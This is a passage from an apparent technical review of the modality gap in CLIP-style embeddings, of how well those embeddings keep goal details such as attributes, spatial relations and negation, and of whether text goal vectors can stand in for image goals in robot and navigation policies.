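Mager and colleagues repeated the digit experiment at 14 temperatures. The distance between centroids fell from 0.75 at a temperature of 0.01 to 0.07 at 0.09, and stayed near that value at higher temperatures. The classifier's accuracy dropped to about 50% over the same range. CLIP's temperature ends training at 0.01, well inside the range that produces a gap.

Their explanation starts from the fact that real encoders make mistakes. Suppose a picture has a cosine similarity of 0.25 with its own caption and 0.30 with a wrong one, and ignore all other captions. At a temperature of 0.01, the loss for this picture is about 5.0. Moving both similarities halfway towards their average still leaves the wrong caption ranked higher, but cuts the loss to about 2.6. At a temperature of 0.07, the same change only reduces the loss from 1.1 to 0.9. So when the temperature is low, an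 encoder that can't fix its errors can lower its loss a lot by squeezing all similarities into a narrow range. A picture's vector can't coincide with one caption's vector and also be about equally similar to many different captions, so this squeezing keeps image and text vectors apart.

Raising the temperature closes the gap but makes CLIP much less accurate, because the low temperature that helps to create the gap also makes CLIP good at telling similar things apart. When Mager and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on COCO and raised the temperature to 0.70, the distance between centroids was 0.02, compared with 0.88 at low temperature. But the model ranked the right caption first for only 50% of photographs instead of 76%, and its accuracy on ImageNet dropped from 52% to 16%.

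### Wrong captions and incomplete ones

Liang and colleagues also attributed the gap to errors in the training data. They simulated six image-text pairs on a sphere, two of them mismatched, and moved the texts towards the images. According to Mager and colleagues' summary, closing the gap increased the loss only at low temperatures and only when the mismatched pairs were present. Closing the gap makes a model more confident, which increases the loss when the caption is wrong.

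*Explaining and Mitigating the Modality Gap in Contrastive Multimodal Learning* (2024) likewise considers mismatched pairs and temperature. Grassucci and colleagues tested its remedy, which is to fix the temperature instead of letting the model learn it. On COCO, this reduced the distance between centroids from 0.47 to 0.12, while the share of retrievals that ranked the correct match first fell only from 74.6% to 73.2%. Mismatched pairs cannot be the whole cause, though, because a gap also appeared in Fahim and colleagues' experiment, where the images in each training pair were identical.

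In *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothesis by Schrodi and colleagues that the gap arises because even a correct caption omits details, so one caption fits many images. The experiments with two image encoders suggest that this difference in information is not necessary for a gap, since neither encoder had more information than the other.

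A caption leaves out details of its picture, which limits how close their vectors can get. Suppose many photographs fit the sentence "a red block in a drawer" and have an average cosine of 0.64 with one another, because they differ in the light, the mug and the position of the block. Then no text vector can have an average cosine above 0.80 with them. This limit rises only if the image encoder discards some of the differences. If a caption's vector coincided with its picture's, that would suggest the encoder had discarded details that a robot might need.

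### Theories from October 2025 to October 2026

Yi and colleagues argue that the underlying cause of the gap is dimension collapse, in which embeddings occupy fewer dimensions than the space has. They prove that the gap would vanish at the lowest possible loss even if each modality's embeddings had to stay in a cone, provided the cones could move freely. If images must lie in one flat subspace and texts in another, the gap instead shrinks to the smallest angle the two subspaces allow. They show that CLIP's embeddings of COCO leave some dimensions unused and that the image and text subspaces overlap only partly.

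Chowers and colleagues dispute that collapse is needed. In their simulations, the vectors start out spread equally in all directions within two separate clusters, and training still leaves a gap. They argue that gradient descent first flattens each cluster along the line that joins them, because it pushes back the points nearest the other modality. Once all images share one position along that line and all texts share another, the attraction to the right partner and the repulsion from the wrong ones cancel out in that direction. Training then aligns pictures with captions in every other direction and leaves the gap unchanged. The proof assumes that attraction and repulsion stay balanced from then on, which was approximately true late in their simulations.

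In this theory, training ends in the toy case above, where every pair has the same offset, at right angles to the content. The two theories are more compatible than they appear. Yi and colleagues describe the lowest loss the encoders could reach, while Chowers and colleagues describe where gradient descent stops, and a solution with a gap can have a loss very close to the minimum. Neither theory covers every case. Chowers and colleagues' proof assumes that the clusters start far apart, but the encoders in Mager and colleagues' digit experiment started with identical weights. It seems likely that several conditions can each produce a gap and that CLIP meets most of them.

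In *Closing the Modality Gap via Simplex-Constrained Representations*, Gupta, Reddy and colleagues (October 2026) propose that the gap comes from the shape of the embedding space. Rotating the whole sphere doesn't change cosines, so many equivalent arrangements are open to a model. They trained small add-on networks on top of the frozen encoders of FLAVA, another image-text model. These networks turn each embedding into a list of non-negative numbers that add up to 1, so images and texts must divide the same total among the same coordinates.

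On COCO, the distance between centroids fell from 0.81 to 0.01 with one such network, but vectors of this kind also lie closer together in general. When Gupta and colleagues divided the distance by the spread within each modality, it fell from 1.00 to 0.24, and the same network without the constraint already reached 0.44. The constraint does seem to help, but most of the apparent closure comes from a change of scale.

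### One direction and four ways to remove it

Sharma and Saxena give the most detailed account of what happens when the gap is removed from a trained model. They tested three CLIP and two SigLIP encoders on several datasets, for a total of 23 combinations. For each combination, they pooled the image and text vectors from half the data and found the direction in which the pooled vectors varied most. On the other half, this direction accounted for 94.4% to 99.9% of the squared distance between the image and text centroids, and a vector's position along it perfectly separated images from texts.

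So real embeddings have something close to the toy case's modality coordinate. The difference is that real images do not all have the same value. Let v be the gap direction, and write β for a vector's coordinate along it. The similarity of image x and text t splits into

x · t = x⊥ · t⊥ + βₓ βₜ

where x⊥ and t⊥ are what remains after removing v. Each coordinate is its modality's average plus a deviation, βₓ = β̄_img + rₓ and βₜ = β̄_txt + rₜ. Multiplying out gives

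x · t = x⊥ · t⊥ + β̄_img β̄_txt + β̄_img rₜ + β̄_txt rₓ + rₓ rₜ

In the toy case the deviations are zero, so the gap only adds a constant −0.36 to every image-text similarity and can't affect a ranking. In a real model, the term β̄_img rₜ differs between captions. Suppose images average +0.6 and two captions have coordinates of −0.55 and −0.65. Their scores then differ by 0.06 before any difference in content is counted, and at a temperature of 0.01 this gives the first caption about 400 times the softmax weight of the second. The model may have learned to use these deviations during training, so deleting them can remove useful information.

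Researchers have used "removing the gap" to mean several operations, and Sharma and Saxena compared four of them. The table shows how much each score changed from that of the unmodified embeddings. Mean recall is the average of how often the right item appears in the top one, five and ten results.

| Operation | Classification accuracy | Retrieval across modalities, mean recall | Retrieval from a mixed pool, NDCG@10 |
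|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the modality's average coordinate along v | −2.1 points | −0.069 | +0.132 |
| Delete the whole coordinate along v | −2.1 points | −0.071 | +0.135 |
| Delete the coordinate and rescale to length 1 | −9.1 points | −0.143 | +0.122 |
| Subtract the modality's full centroid and rescale | +2.5 points | −0.014 | +0.169 |

All four operations made it easier to find the matching item in a mixed pool, but made ordinary image-text retrieval worse. Classification improved in some cases and worsened in others. The first two operations left almost exactly the same distance between centroids, about 0.058, so the distance alone isn't enough to tell what an operation has removed.

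Sharma and Saxena explain each effect with the decomposition. For classification, they subtracted the average coordinate from the image only, which changes each class's score by an amount that depends on the class name's coordinate. This altered 27% of predictions. Of all images, 7.8% went from right to wrong and 5.8% from wrong to right, a net loss of about 2 percentage points.

Rescaling hurts ordinary retrieval because the remainders differ in length. A candidate with a large coordinate along v has a short remainder, which rescaling stretches more than the others. Mean recall dropped from 0.851 to 0.707, and leaving out the rescaling would only bring it back to about 0.78. Sharma and Saxena derived a correction from the geometry that penalises candidates with short remainders by more than the rescaling had favoured them. This raised recall to 0.844, and a single correction for all models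 and datasets reached 0.841.

The benefit is clearest in the mixed pool. Over the 48 settings, deleting the coordinate raised NDCG@10 from 0.0002 to 0.216, and subtracting the full centroids raised it to 0.242, which is still far below the maximum of 1. Deleting the direction with the second-most variation had almost no effect (0.0013).

Sharma and Saxena also report that subtracting the full centroids left the image and text distributions different in 21 of the 23 combinations. The toy case therefore describes the average offset well but doesn't fully describe the other differences. When they applied their account to an encoder of a different design, it correctly predicted the sign of 10 of 12 effects, but only one of seven predicted ranges contained the measured value.

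### Which uses the gap harms

Much of the disagreement over whether the gap is a defect comes from researchers using the space for different things. The case for leaving it alone mostly concerns ranking items of one modality against a query from the other. Liang and colleagues found that widening the gap sometimes improved zero-shot classification and fairness, and they did not think that having no gap was clearly desirable. Yi and colleagues found that shifting CLIP's image vectors towards its text vectors lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, from 89% to 81%. Keeping only the dimensions that images and texts share reduced the angle between the image and text centroids even further, from 75 degrees to 5, but accuracy was still 86%.

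Training to close the gap has had mixed results for ranking too. Fahim and colleagues report better classification after adding loss terms for alignment and uniformity. Mager and colleagues tried the same terms and got 44% on ImageNet, compared with 52% for ordinary fine-tuning. Their own method swaps some of the wrong captions that an image is compared with for other images, and some of the wrong images that a caption is compared with for other captions. It reached 54% when it swapped 1% of the items and 46% when it swapped half.

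Chowers and colleagues regard the gap as a defect because it makes rankings fragile. Just rewording the text prompts can reduce a model's accuracy by more than 6%. They argue that when noise moves two captions, the boundary between images nearer one and images nearer the other pivots, and images far from the captions are the most likely to end up on the other side. They therefore move the texts towards the images, but only along a direction in which the texts don't vary, so each image's nearest caption stays the same. In their tests, this made predictions more stable under random noise and rounding of the vectors, and improved accuracy on reworded answers, without reducing accuracy on clean data.

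Grassucci and colleagues report that the gap harms tasks that depend on absolute distances. In clustering, for example, pictures of cats and sentences about cats should form one group, but the gap splits them. To close it, they added one loss term that penalises the distance between matched pairs and another that spreads the pairs' midpoints over the sphere. On COCO, this raised a clustering score called V-measure from 13.0 to 23.6, on a scale from 0 to 100. They conclude that closing the gap hardly affects retrieval, but their own COCO retrieval result fell from 74.6% to 70.3%.

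None of these studies tested a policy. Giving a text goal to a policy trained on pictures is more like clustering or mixed search than ranking, because the policy receives one vector with no alternatives to compare it with. Closing the gap may therefore help, but it can bring the image and text centroids together while leaving matched pairs far apart. When Mager and colleagues swapped 1% of the items, the distance between centroids fell from 0.88 to 0.12, but their measure of the distance between matched pairs fell only from 1.38 to 0.83. Grassucci and colleagues found that loss terms from Fahim and colleagues reduced the gap from 0.47 to 0.17 but moved matched pairs further apart, lowering their average cosine from 0.34 to 0.11. Grassucci and colleagues' own method raised that cosine to 0.77, which still leaves an angle of about 40 degrees between a picture and its caption.

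## Which parts of a goal the shared vector keeps

The third premise of the interchangeability claim is that the goal vector keeps the facts that distinguish the wanted outcome from the alternatives. If the vector lacks those facts, closing the modality gap would not help the robot.

### Sufficient goal vectors

A goal vector is sufficient for a task if successful and failed outcomes get distinguishable vectors. For an image encoder f, this means at least that f(x) ≠ f(y) whenever picture x shows a success and picture y shows a failure. In practice, the difference must also be larger than the variation from lighting and camera noise. For text, sentences that ask for incompatible outcomes need distinguishable vectors.

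Whether the vector keeps enough of the goal depends on the task. A vector that records only that a red block is inside a drawer is enough for tidying a table, but not for putting the block in the drawer's left corner. A policy often has no other information about its goal. *Multimodal Diffusion Transformer* (Reuss, Yağmurlu et al., 2024), for example, turns each goal image or instruction into a single token with a frozen CLIP encoder.

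A fact may be absent from a vector, or present but hard to read out. Researchers usually check whether it is present with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on vectors with known labels. If the probe labels new vectors correctly, the fact is present. A failed probe is weaker evidence of absence, since the vector may hold the fact in a form that a linear classifier can't use. The other common test is a text match, where CLIP picks the caption with the higher cosine similarity to the picture.

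Matching text to an image can fail even when both vectors encode the same fact, such as a block's colour. Suppose a red block shifts the image vector by u and a blue one by −u, the words "red" and "blue" shift the text vector by w and −w, and nothing else in the vectors overlaps with u or w. The right colour word then adds u · w to the similarity and the wrong one subtracts it. If u and w are at right angles, u · w is zero and both words give the same similarity, although a probe could recover the colour from either vector.

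This case is especially bad for the interchangeability claim. A policy trained on image goals can learn to use u, much as a probe does, but a text goal encodes colour along w, which the policy has never learned to use. The text match is therefore a better guide to whether text goals could replace image goals than a probe on image vectors, which indicates only whether image goals could work.

### Tests with nearly identical captions

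The best-known tests pair a picture with a correct caption and a wrong one that uses mostly the same words. Each item in Winoground, from 2022, has two pictures and two captions, and the captions use the same words in a different order. On its strictest measure, the group score, a model gets a point only if it picks the right caption for both pictures and the right picture for both captions. The similarity of both matched pairs must therefore be higher than that of both mismatched pairs. If the four similarities were independent random numbers, that would happen one time in six (about 17%).

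ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order) also rearranges the words of a caption. Its relation test is a choice between two captions, so chance is 50%. Reported scores for CLIP vary. The test's creators reported 59.0%, averaged over relations. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (Garg and Shani, 2026) counts every example equally and reports 51.8% for the same model. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) reports 63%. All three scores are low for a task with two options.

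Critics pointed out that a model can solve some of these tests from the text alone. A rearranged caption such as "a drawer in a red block" is implausible whatever the picture shows, so a model can reject it without using the image. SugarCrepe (2023) therefore uses fluent wrong captions written by a language model. According to Garg and Shani, models that see only the text score at most 50% on two of its subtests, where humans score 97% and 99%. CLIP scored 69.3% when the wrong caption had a different relation word and 61.5% when two objects had swapped places. A later version, SugarCrepe++, adds a second correct wording, and both must outscore the wrong caption, according to *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026). That is closer to what a robot needs, since users will phrase the same goal in different ways.

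SugarCrepe only tests whether a model can choose the right caption for a picture. BiVLC adds a picture for the wrong caption and uses the group score. *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models* (Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues, 2026) introduces BiSCoR-Ctrl, a stricter test of this kind that uses rendered scenes of simple objects. The two pictures in each item have the same layout and differ only in which object has which colour, size, material or quantity.

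The table compares CLIP (ViT-B/32) with newer encoders of the same size class. The ARO figures come from Garg and Shani, and the others come from Miranda and colleagues.

| Test | Chance | CLIP | Newer encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, relations | 50% | 51.8% | 46.3% (SigLIP) |
| SugarCrepe, all items | 50% | 73.0% | 84.4% (Perception Encoder) |
| SugarCrepe, swaps only | 50% | 63.3% | 76.8% (Perception Encoder) |
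| BiVLC, all items | 17% | 36.8% | 41.5% (Perception Encoder) |
| BiVLC, swaps only | 17% | 13.7% | 13.4% (Perception Encoder) |
| BiSCoR-Ctrl | 17% | 1.4% | 8.5% (Perception Encoder), 4.5% (SigLIP 2) |

Newer encoders are better at choosing between two captions for one picture. The gain mostly disappears when the model must also choose between pictures, and BiVLC's swaps show no gain at all. Making the model larger doesn't seem to fix this either, as the largest Perception Encoder scored only 3.8% on BiSCoR-Ctrl.

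A model can score below chance because the four similarities in an item are not independent. If one caption scores higher with both pictures, for instance because its wording is more typical of captions in general, the model always fails the item. A score of 1.4% suggests that such biases usually outweigh any information in the vectors about which object has which property.

### Objects and their attributes

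These encoders keep object category better than any other part of a goal. Their high ImageNet accuracy is good evidence that a goal vector can distinguish a block from a mug, at least when the scene resembles an ordinary photograph. Robot scenes may not resemble one, and *Integrating Symbolic Planning and Continuous Control via Multi-Modal Goal Embeddings* (Hamm, 2026) found that CLIP grounds rendered scenes of a simulated robot arm only weakly.

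A goal may also require the right attribute on the right object. For example, the vector must distinguish a red block and a blue mug from a blue block and a red mug. Koishigarina and colleagues tested this on rendered scenes with two objects. CLIP picked the correct caption over one with the attributes swapped in only 50% to 58% of cases. But a linear probe could name a given object's colour or other attribute with 95% to 99% accuracy from the image vector, and 99% to 100% from the text vector. The probe was tested on combinations it had not seen in training, and random guessing would have scored 12% to 25%.

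The probes might do well even if the vectors didn't link attributes to objects, so Koishigarina and colleagues also trained encoders to recognise the attributes in a scene without making that link. Probes on those encoders reached 66% accuracy for images and 85% for text. The lower score for images makes the image result the more convincing of the two. But as the number of objects in a scene rose, accuracy on image vectors fell from about 90% to about 60%, while accuracy on text vectors stayed above 80%.

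Koishigarina and colleagues then compared the directions that the image and text probes relied on. Their cosine similarity was between 0.09 and 0.20, so they were nearly at right angles, like u and w in the illustration above. Training a single matrix to transform the text vectors, with swapped captions as wrong answers, raised the similarity to between 0.65 and 0.78 and caption accuracy on one set of scenes from 58% to 95%. Accuracy on SugarCrepe's swaps rose less, from 62% to 74%, and accuracy at naming single objects fell slightly.

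Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that the problem lies deeper, in the geometry of unit vectors compared by cosine. Their proof about attributes has three steps:

1. A picture of two objects should be similar to pictures of each object alone and dissimilar to everything else. The best vector for it is the sum of the two objects' vectors, scaled to length 1.
2. A red block should still be more similar to other blocks than to a mug, so its vector is the block's vector with a small shift towards "red".
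3. A red block with a blue mug therefore gets block + red + mug + blue. A blue block with a red mug gets the same sum in a different order, and so the same vector.

The proof depends on the assumption that "red" shifts every object's vector in the same direction, apart from small random differences. Real encoders cannot satisfy this exactly, because Koishigarina and colleagues' probes could tell swapped scenes apart, which would be impossible if the scenes had identical vectors. The proof is better read as an explanation of why good categorisation conflicts with attribute binding than as a limit on what CLIP's vectors contain. Kang and colleagues also conclude that retraining or reprojecting the embeddings cannot solve the problem, but the success of a single matrix on two-object scenes suggests otherwise, at least for simple cases.

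Miranda and colleagues recovered colours another way, without changing the encoders. They cut each picture into crops and each caption into phrases such as "red block", found the best-matching crop for each phrase and averaged the similarities. CLIP's group score for colour rose from 1.5% to 76.5%, and SigLIP 2's from 3.7% to 94.9%. The encoders can match a colour to an object when they encode the object alone, but a policy that receives one vector for the whole goal doesn't benefit from this.

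### Spatial relations

*Discarded or Unreachable?* (Mostajabdaveh and Zhou, 2026), the most thorough study of spatial relations, tested left and right on ten encoders, including CLIP and SigLIP 2. It used pairs of photographs from the What's Up test that differ only in the position of one of two objects. Given a caption, the encoders ranked the matching photograph above the other 50.2% of the time on average, which is about chance. Yet a linear probe on the image vector told left from right with 65% to 94% accuracy.

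Mostajabdaveh and Zhou improved the probe by using mirror images. Let z(I) be the vector of a picture and z(FI) the vector of its mirror image. The vector splits into two parts:

z⁺ = ½ ( z(I) + z(FI) ) and z⁻ = ½ ( z(I) − z(FI) )

A picture and its mirror image have the same z⁺, so anything that tells them apart must be in z⁻. Probes on z⁻ alone reached 77% to 99% accuracy. To test whether better wording could recover this information, the researchers searched a million captions for a pair that separated left from right. On photographs held out from the search, nine encoders stayed near chance and the tenth reached about 68%. So for these simple photographs, the image vector contains the left-right relation, but ordinary text can't be used to extract it.

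In cluttered photographs, the relation seems to be missing from the vector altogether. On a set of everyday scenes, probes on the image vector scored 48% to 54%. A calculation from the separate patch features, which the encoders pool into the final vector, scored 72% to 75% on the same scenes. So the patch features contain information about where things are, but pooling loses it.

In a controlled experiment, the same researchers pasted two objects onto a plain background and rotated the arrangement in steps of 90 degrees. From the final vector, they could almost always tell whether the objects were side by side or one above the other. For nine of the ten encoders, they could not tell which object was on which side, even with non-linear classifiers. From the patch features, they could identify all four arrangements with 81% to 99% accuracy. It is still unknown why pooling discards the order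 here but keeps it in the simple photographs.

*Sophon* (2026) also reports about 85% accuracy on direction using the middle layers of either SigLIP or DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text. Bolya and colleagues similarly found that Perception Encoder's spatial information is easier to use in its intermediate layers than at its output.

Text vectors lose relations too. Garg and Shani changed one relation word in a caption, such as "on" to "beneath", and the average cosine similarity between the original and edited captions was 0.992. Changing a colour lowered it to 0.943. They then trained a probe to identify the relation from original captions and measured how often it gave the new answer for the edited ones. As a baseline, they ran the same procedure on word counts. CLIP's text vector kept 94% of the baseline's signal for colours but only 19% for relations. Their captions usually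 described five relations at once, which accounts for part of the loss. With a single sentence, which is closer to a robot command, it kept 98% for colours and 52% for relations.

CLIP-style models have barely improved at distinguishing left from right. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou searched 118,287 photographs with descriptions such as "a dog to the left of a sofa" and compared each correct photograph with others that showed the same kinds of object in reversed positions. An original CLIP model scored the correct photograph higher 51.0% of the time, and the largest SigLIP 2 model did so 52.7% of the time. When the researchers added a score computed from the positions of image patches, accuracy rose to between 81% and 96%.

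More captions about relations don't seem to be enough. The same researchers trained 24 CLIP models from scratch, with up to 100% of captions stating a true relation, and average accuracy stayed at 50.0%. At 100%, the vectors for "left" and "right" still had a cosine similarity of 0.987. The scale of the experiment may explain this, since small models trained on simple synthetic scenes have learned the distinction elsewhere.

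Vertical relations are somewhat easier, with text-match accuracies between 50.5% and 72.8% on What's Up's photographs of objects on or under others. Because the study's method depends on mirroring and rotation, it can't show whether the shared vector keeps relations such as "behind", or containment, as in "in the drawer". The evidence on text vectors is a reason for caution about those relations, but it doesn't prove that the shared vector loses them.

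### Number and negation

Radford and colleagues found CLIP weak at counting, and BiSCoR-Ctrl suggests that newer encoders are too. The two captions in each of its quantity items contain the same elements, so a model has to attach each number to the right objects. The group score was 3.3% for CLIP and between 3.1% and 9.4% for the four SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder models. Matching phrases to crops helped much less than it did for colour, with scores between 2.5% and 20.2%, perhaps because a crop of one block doesn't show how many blocks there are. An instruction like "put three blocks in the drawer" is therefore a poor candidate for a CLIP goal vector.

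The shared vector also represents negation unreliably. Kang and colleagues note that a search engine based on CLIP returns yellow coats for the query "not a yellow coat". On the COCO part of NegBench, a negation test where random guessing scores 25%, they measured 39.2% for CLIP and 26.3% for SigLIP. A version of CLIP fine-tuned on captions with shuffled words scored 31.4%, so training on word order did not help with negation.

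Kang and colleagues' geometric argument also covers negation. They require a phrase and its negation to be less similar than any other pair of texts, which forces "not a mug" to have the opposite vector to "mug". But "not a mug" and "not a block" should be more similar than "mug" and "block", because almost everything that is not a mug is also not a block. Opposite vectors make the two similarities equal, since (−x) · (−y) = x · y.

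A robot can do without the first of these requirements. It only needs "a drawer with no block in it" to be distinguishable from "a drawer with a block in it", and nothing in the geometry rules that out. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou cite studies in which negation, like attribute binding, was present in the vectors but not aligned between images and text. Until it is aligned, "an empty drawer" is probably safer wording than "a drawer with no block in it".

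### Particular objects and relative changes

Some goals involve one particular object, such as the user's own mug among several similar ones. A photograph can show a chip in the mug's rim, but CLIP may not encode it because captions rarely mention such details. ARO and SugarCrepe provide little evidence about this, as they test kinds of object, attributes and relations.

A sentence may also fit several objects. When Mostajabdaveh and Zhou built their search test, they found that "the chair" did not identify a particular one in rooms with many chairs. They moved such ambiguous items, and items with very small objects, to a separate set, where even their patch-based method did 3 to 5 percentage points worse.

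Other goals describe a change from the present. As Myers and colleagues point out, an instruction such as "move the metal pan to the left" describes what should differ between the start and the end, not the whole final scene. A photograph of the final scene therefore doesn't show whether the robot succeeded. A robot that leaves the pan in the middle of the table has succeeded if the pan started on the right and failed if it started on the left. The final picture is the same in both cases, so an encoder that sees only that picture can't give them different vectors.

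The policy sees the pan's starting position at first, but once the pan moves, the current view no longer shows where it started. A policy without memory might keep pushing it left. Myers and colleagues deal with this by matching instructions to pairs of images, one of the start and one of the goal. An ordinary image goal avoids the problem by showing exactly where the pan should end up, but that also makes it a different goal from the instruction.

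### What pictures fix and sentences leave open

A sentence describes a set of acceptable final scenes, while a photograph shows only one of them, including details that are irrelevant to the goal. Given a photograph of a red block in a drawer, a robot that takes it literally might also move a mug to match its position in the photograph.

Sentences have the opposite problem of leaving details out. "Put the red block in the drawer" doesn't specify which drawer, which way up the block should be or whether to close the drawer afterwards. Often the user doesn't care about these details, but an instruction to put a full glass on a shelf also leaves out that the glass should stay upright, which a photograph would show.

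The text and image goals can therefore differ in content even with no modality gap. Suppose a photograph's vector is the sum of two parts, one for the block in the drawer and one for the mug's position, and the mug part averages to zero over all the photographs that fit the sentence. An ideal text vector would then contain only the block part. But every goal vector in training specified a position for the mug. The policy might ignore the missing part, or it might treat zero as a position and move the mug there.

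This makes comparisons between image goals and text goals hard to interpret. If a robot does worse with text, the cause may be how CLIP encodes the sentence, or that the sentence contains fewer facts than the image. Hamm separates these causes by writing language goals and symbolic goals (lists of true-or-false statements) that express exactly the same facts, so any difference in success comes from the encoding.

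## Giving a text goal to a policy trained on image goals

The fourth premise of the interchangeability claim is that a policy trained on image vectors will also act on the facts that matter when it receives text vectors. The direct test is to train a policy on image goals, replace the goal vector with one from the text encoder, and change nothing else. Majumdar and colleagues did this in 2022 with a navigating agent, which found the named object in 15% to 31% of attempts, depending on the test set. Hamm did it with a simulated robot arm in a master's thesis at RWTH Aachen University in July 2026, and the arm's success rate fell by between half and two thirds.

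### Training on photographs and testing on names

ZSON, the agent that Majumdar and colleagues built, learns image-goal navigation. It starts somewhere in a simulated home, receives a photograph taken elsewhere in that home and has to find the spot where the camera stood. At each step it can move forward 25 cm, turn 30 degrees left or right, or stop. It succeeds if it stops within 1 metre of the spot.

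CLIP's image encoder turns the goal photograph into a vector of 1,024 numbers. A network that isn't part of CLIP processes the agent's camera images. Its output is joined to the goal vector and a code for the agent's previous action, and an LSTM, a network with a memory, uses the result to give a probability for each action. CLIP affects the agent only through the goal vector, so ZSON is a good test of whether a text embedding can replace an image embedding.

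Training uses reinforcement learning with the reward

r = r_stop + r_angle − Δd − Δα − 0.01

Here r_stop is 5 if the agent stops within 1 metre of the goal, and r_angle is another 5 if it also faces within 25 degrees of the direction the camera pointed. Δd is the change in walking distance to the goal, so the agent earns some reward for every step closer. Δα is the change in the angle to the goal direction and counts only within a metre of the goal. The constant penalises wasted steps. The simulator provides the true positions, so the reward doesn't use CLIP similarity.

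Because the goals were photographs, the training data needed no labels. Majumdar and colleagues sampled 9,000 routes in each of 800 scanned homes from the HM3D collection. They added goal photographs at four headings, for a total of 36 million episodes. Each agent trained for 500 million steps.

In the test, CLIP's text encoder converted an object name such as "sofa" into a vector, which replaced the photograph's vector. The encoder received only the name, without a template like "A photo of a". The agent then had to find any sofa in a home it had never seen. It succeeded in 31.3% of episodes in Gibson and 25.5% in HM3D, both tested with six object categories, and in 15.3% in MP3D, tested with 21.

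These were good results for 2022. ZER, an earlier agent that translates object names into image goals, had reached 11.3% in Gibson, and CLIP on Wheels had reached 11.1% in MP3D. An agent trained on 40,000 human demonstrations of object finding scored 32.8% in HM3D and 25.3% in MP3D. ZSON had no such training and came within about 7 points of it in HM3D and 10 points in MP3D.

A small demonstration gives the clearest sign that the words steered the agent. Majumdar and colleagues started the agent from the same doorway five times for each of four instructions. It went to the bathroom for "Find a bathroom sink" and to the kitchen for "Find a kitchen sink". It also chose the right room for "Find a sink and a toilet" and "Find a sink and a stove", which don't name a room. Only the text vector differed between the instructions, so the agent must have used it. But the demonstration covered a single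 house, chosen as an illustration.

### What the ZSON scores leave open

In Gibson, the same agent succeeded in 36.9% of episodes with image goals, 5.6 points above the 31.3% for object names. This gap doesn't measure the loss from replacing image goals with text, because the two scores come from different tasks. An image goal requires the agent to find one particular viewpoint, while a name allows it to stop at any object of the right kind. The test episodes and homes also differ. If finding any sofa is the easier task, the true loss could be much larger than 5.6 points.

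Majumdar and colleagues do not report a fair comparison of text and image goals, which would keep the homes, starting points and targets the same and give the agent either the vector of the word "sofa" or the vector of a photograph of a sofa. Their results table also has no agent with a blank or random goal vector, so it is unclear how often an agent would end up next to a chair just by wandering and stopping.

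The choice of checkpoint, a copy of the agent saved during training, favours the text score. Majumdar and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the highest object-finding success on validation data, so although the agent never trained on text goals, they used labelled text-goal episodes to select it.

Further training gives a better hint of how much the swap from image to text goals lowered the agent's success rate. Majumdar and colleagues trained the finished agent further on the object-finding task itself, with names as goals. Success rose from 25.5% to 49.6% in HM3D after 100 million more steps, and from 15.3% to 22.9% in MP3D after 25 million. Some of that gain must come from practice at searching for objects rather than from learning to use text vectors, so the 24-point gain in HM3D is more like an upper limit on the drop caused by the swap than an estimate of it.

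The most informative result for the fourth premise comes from an ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a system at a time. Majumdar and colleagues varied the network that processes camera images and the set of training homes, then tested every version in Gibson.

| Camera network | Training homes | Success with image goals | Success with text goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, no pretraining | 72 | 33.3% | 15.3% |
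| Small, no pretraining | 800 | 31.1% | 20.9% |
| Larger, pretrained | 72 | 37.8% | 24.7% |
| Larger, pretrained | 800 | 36.9% | 31.3% |

Success on image goals is a poor guide to how well a policy will work with text goals. With the pretrained network, when the number of training homes rose from 72 to 800, image-goal success fell by 0.9 points and text-goal success rose by 6.6. The small network shows the same pattern. Choosing by image-goal success alone would favor the agent trained on 72 homes, which is clearly worse with text.

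One possible explanation is that an agent trained in few homes learns to match details of the goal photograph, such as a particular wallpaper, that a text vector doesn't contain. With 800 homes, it may have to rely more on the kinds of object and room, which a text vector also represents. Alternatively, the larger set may teach the agent to search better. The 72 homes also came from a different collection of scans, so the number of homes was not the only thing that changed.

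### Object navigation in 2025 and 2026

Zero-shot object navigation (finding objects without training on that task) has improved a great deal since ZSON. *AERR-Nav* (2026) reports 72.3% in HM3D and 47.9% in MP3D, and lists ZSON at 25.5% and 15.3%. *MarvisNav* (2026) lists another system, OpenFrontier, at 77.3% in HM3D and 40.7% in MP3D. In *Bridging the 2D-3D Gap* (2026), a zero-shot system scored 73.6% in HM3D, almost the same as the best agent trained on the task (73.7%).

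Scores from different papers are hard to compare. HM3D has two versions, and *MarvisNav* reports 55.5% for one system on the older version and 72.4% on the newer one. *PSG-Nav* (2026) lists ApexNav, a 2025 system, at 59.6%, while *Bridging the 2D-3D Gap* lists it at 76.2%. ZSON's HM3D score dates from 2022, so it is probably for the older version. The best clearly comparable score on that version in *MarvisNav*'s comparison is 60.0%.

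This progress is little evidence for or against the fourth premise, because none of these systems gives a text vector to a policy trained on image vectors. Like CLIP on Wheels, they compare words with pictures or reason about both. In *Room-Mediated Co-occurrence for Zero-Shot Object-Centric Semantic Navigation via Frontier Scoring* (2026), for example, the robot builds a map, and a vision-language model scores the edges of the explored area by how promising they look for finding the named object. The method reached 53.9% in HM3D. *SkillNav* (2026) uses Google's Gemini-3-Flash-Preview and involves no training.

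### The same swap with a robot arm

Hamm provides the comparison that ZSON lacks, with the same policies, tasks and scoring for both kinds of goal. The simulated arm works at a table with a drawer, a small green block and a large orange cylinder. There are five tasks:

- close the drawer
- put the block on top of the drawer unit
- take the block out of the drawer, put it on top and close the drawer
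- push the cylinder to a given quarter of the table, then open the drawer
- close the drawer, then push the cylinder

CLIP's frozen image encoder processes both the camera image and the goal picture. The policy learns from recordings of a scripted expert using contrastive reinforcement learning. One network, φ, turns the current state and a possible action into a vector, and another, ψ, does the same for the goal. Their dot product φ(s, a) · ψ(g) scores how likely the action is to lead to the goal. Training raises this score when the goal is a later frame of the same recording and lowers it when the goal comes from a different recording. The policy then learns to prefer actions with high scores and, partly, to copy the expert.

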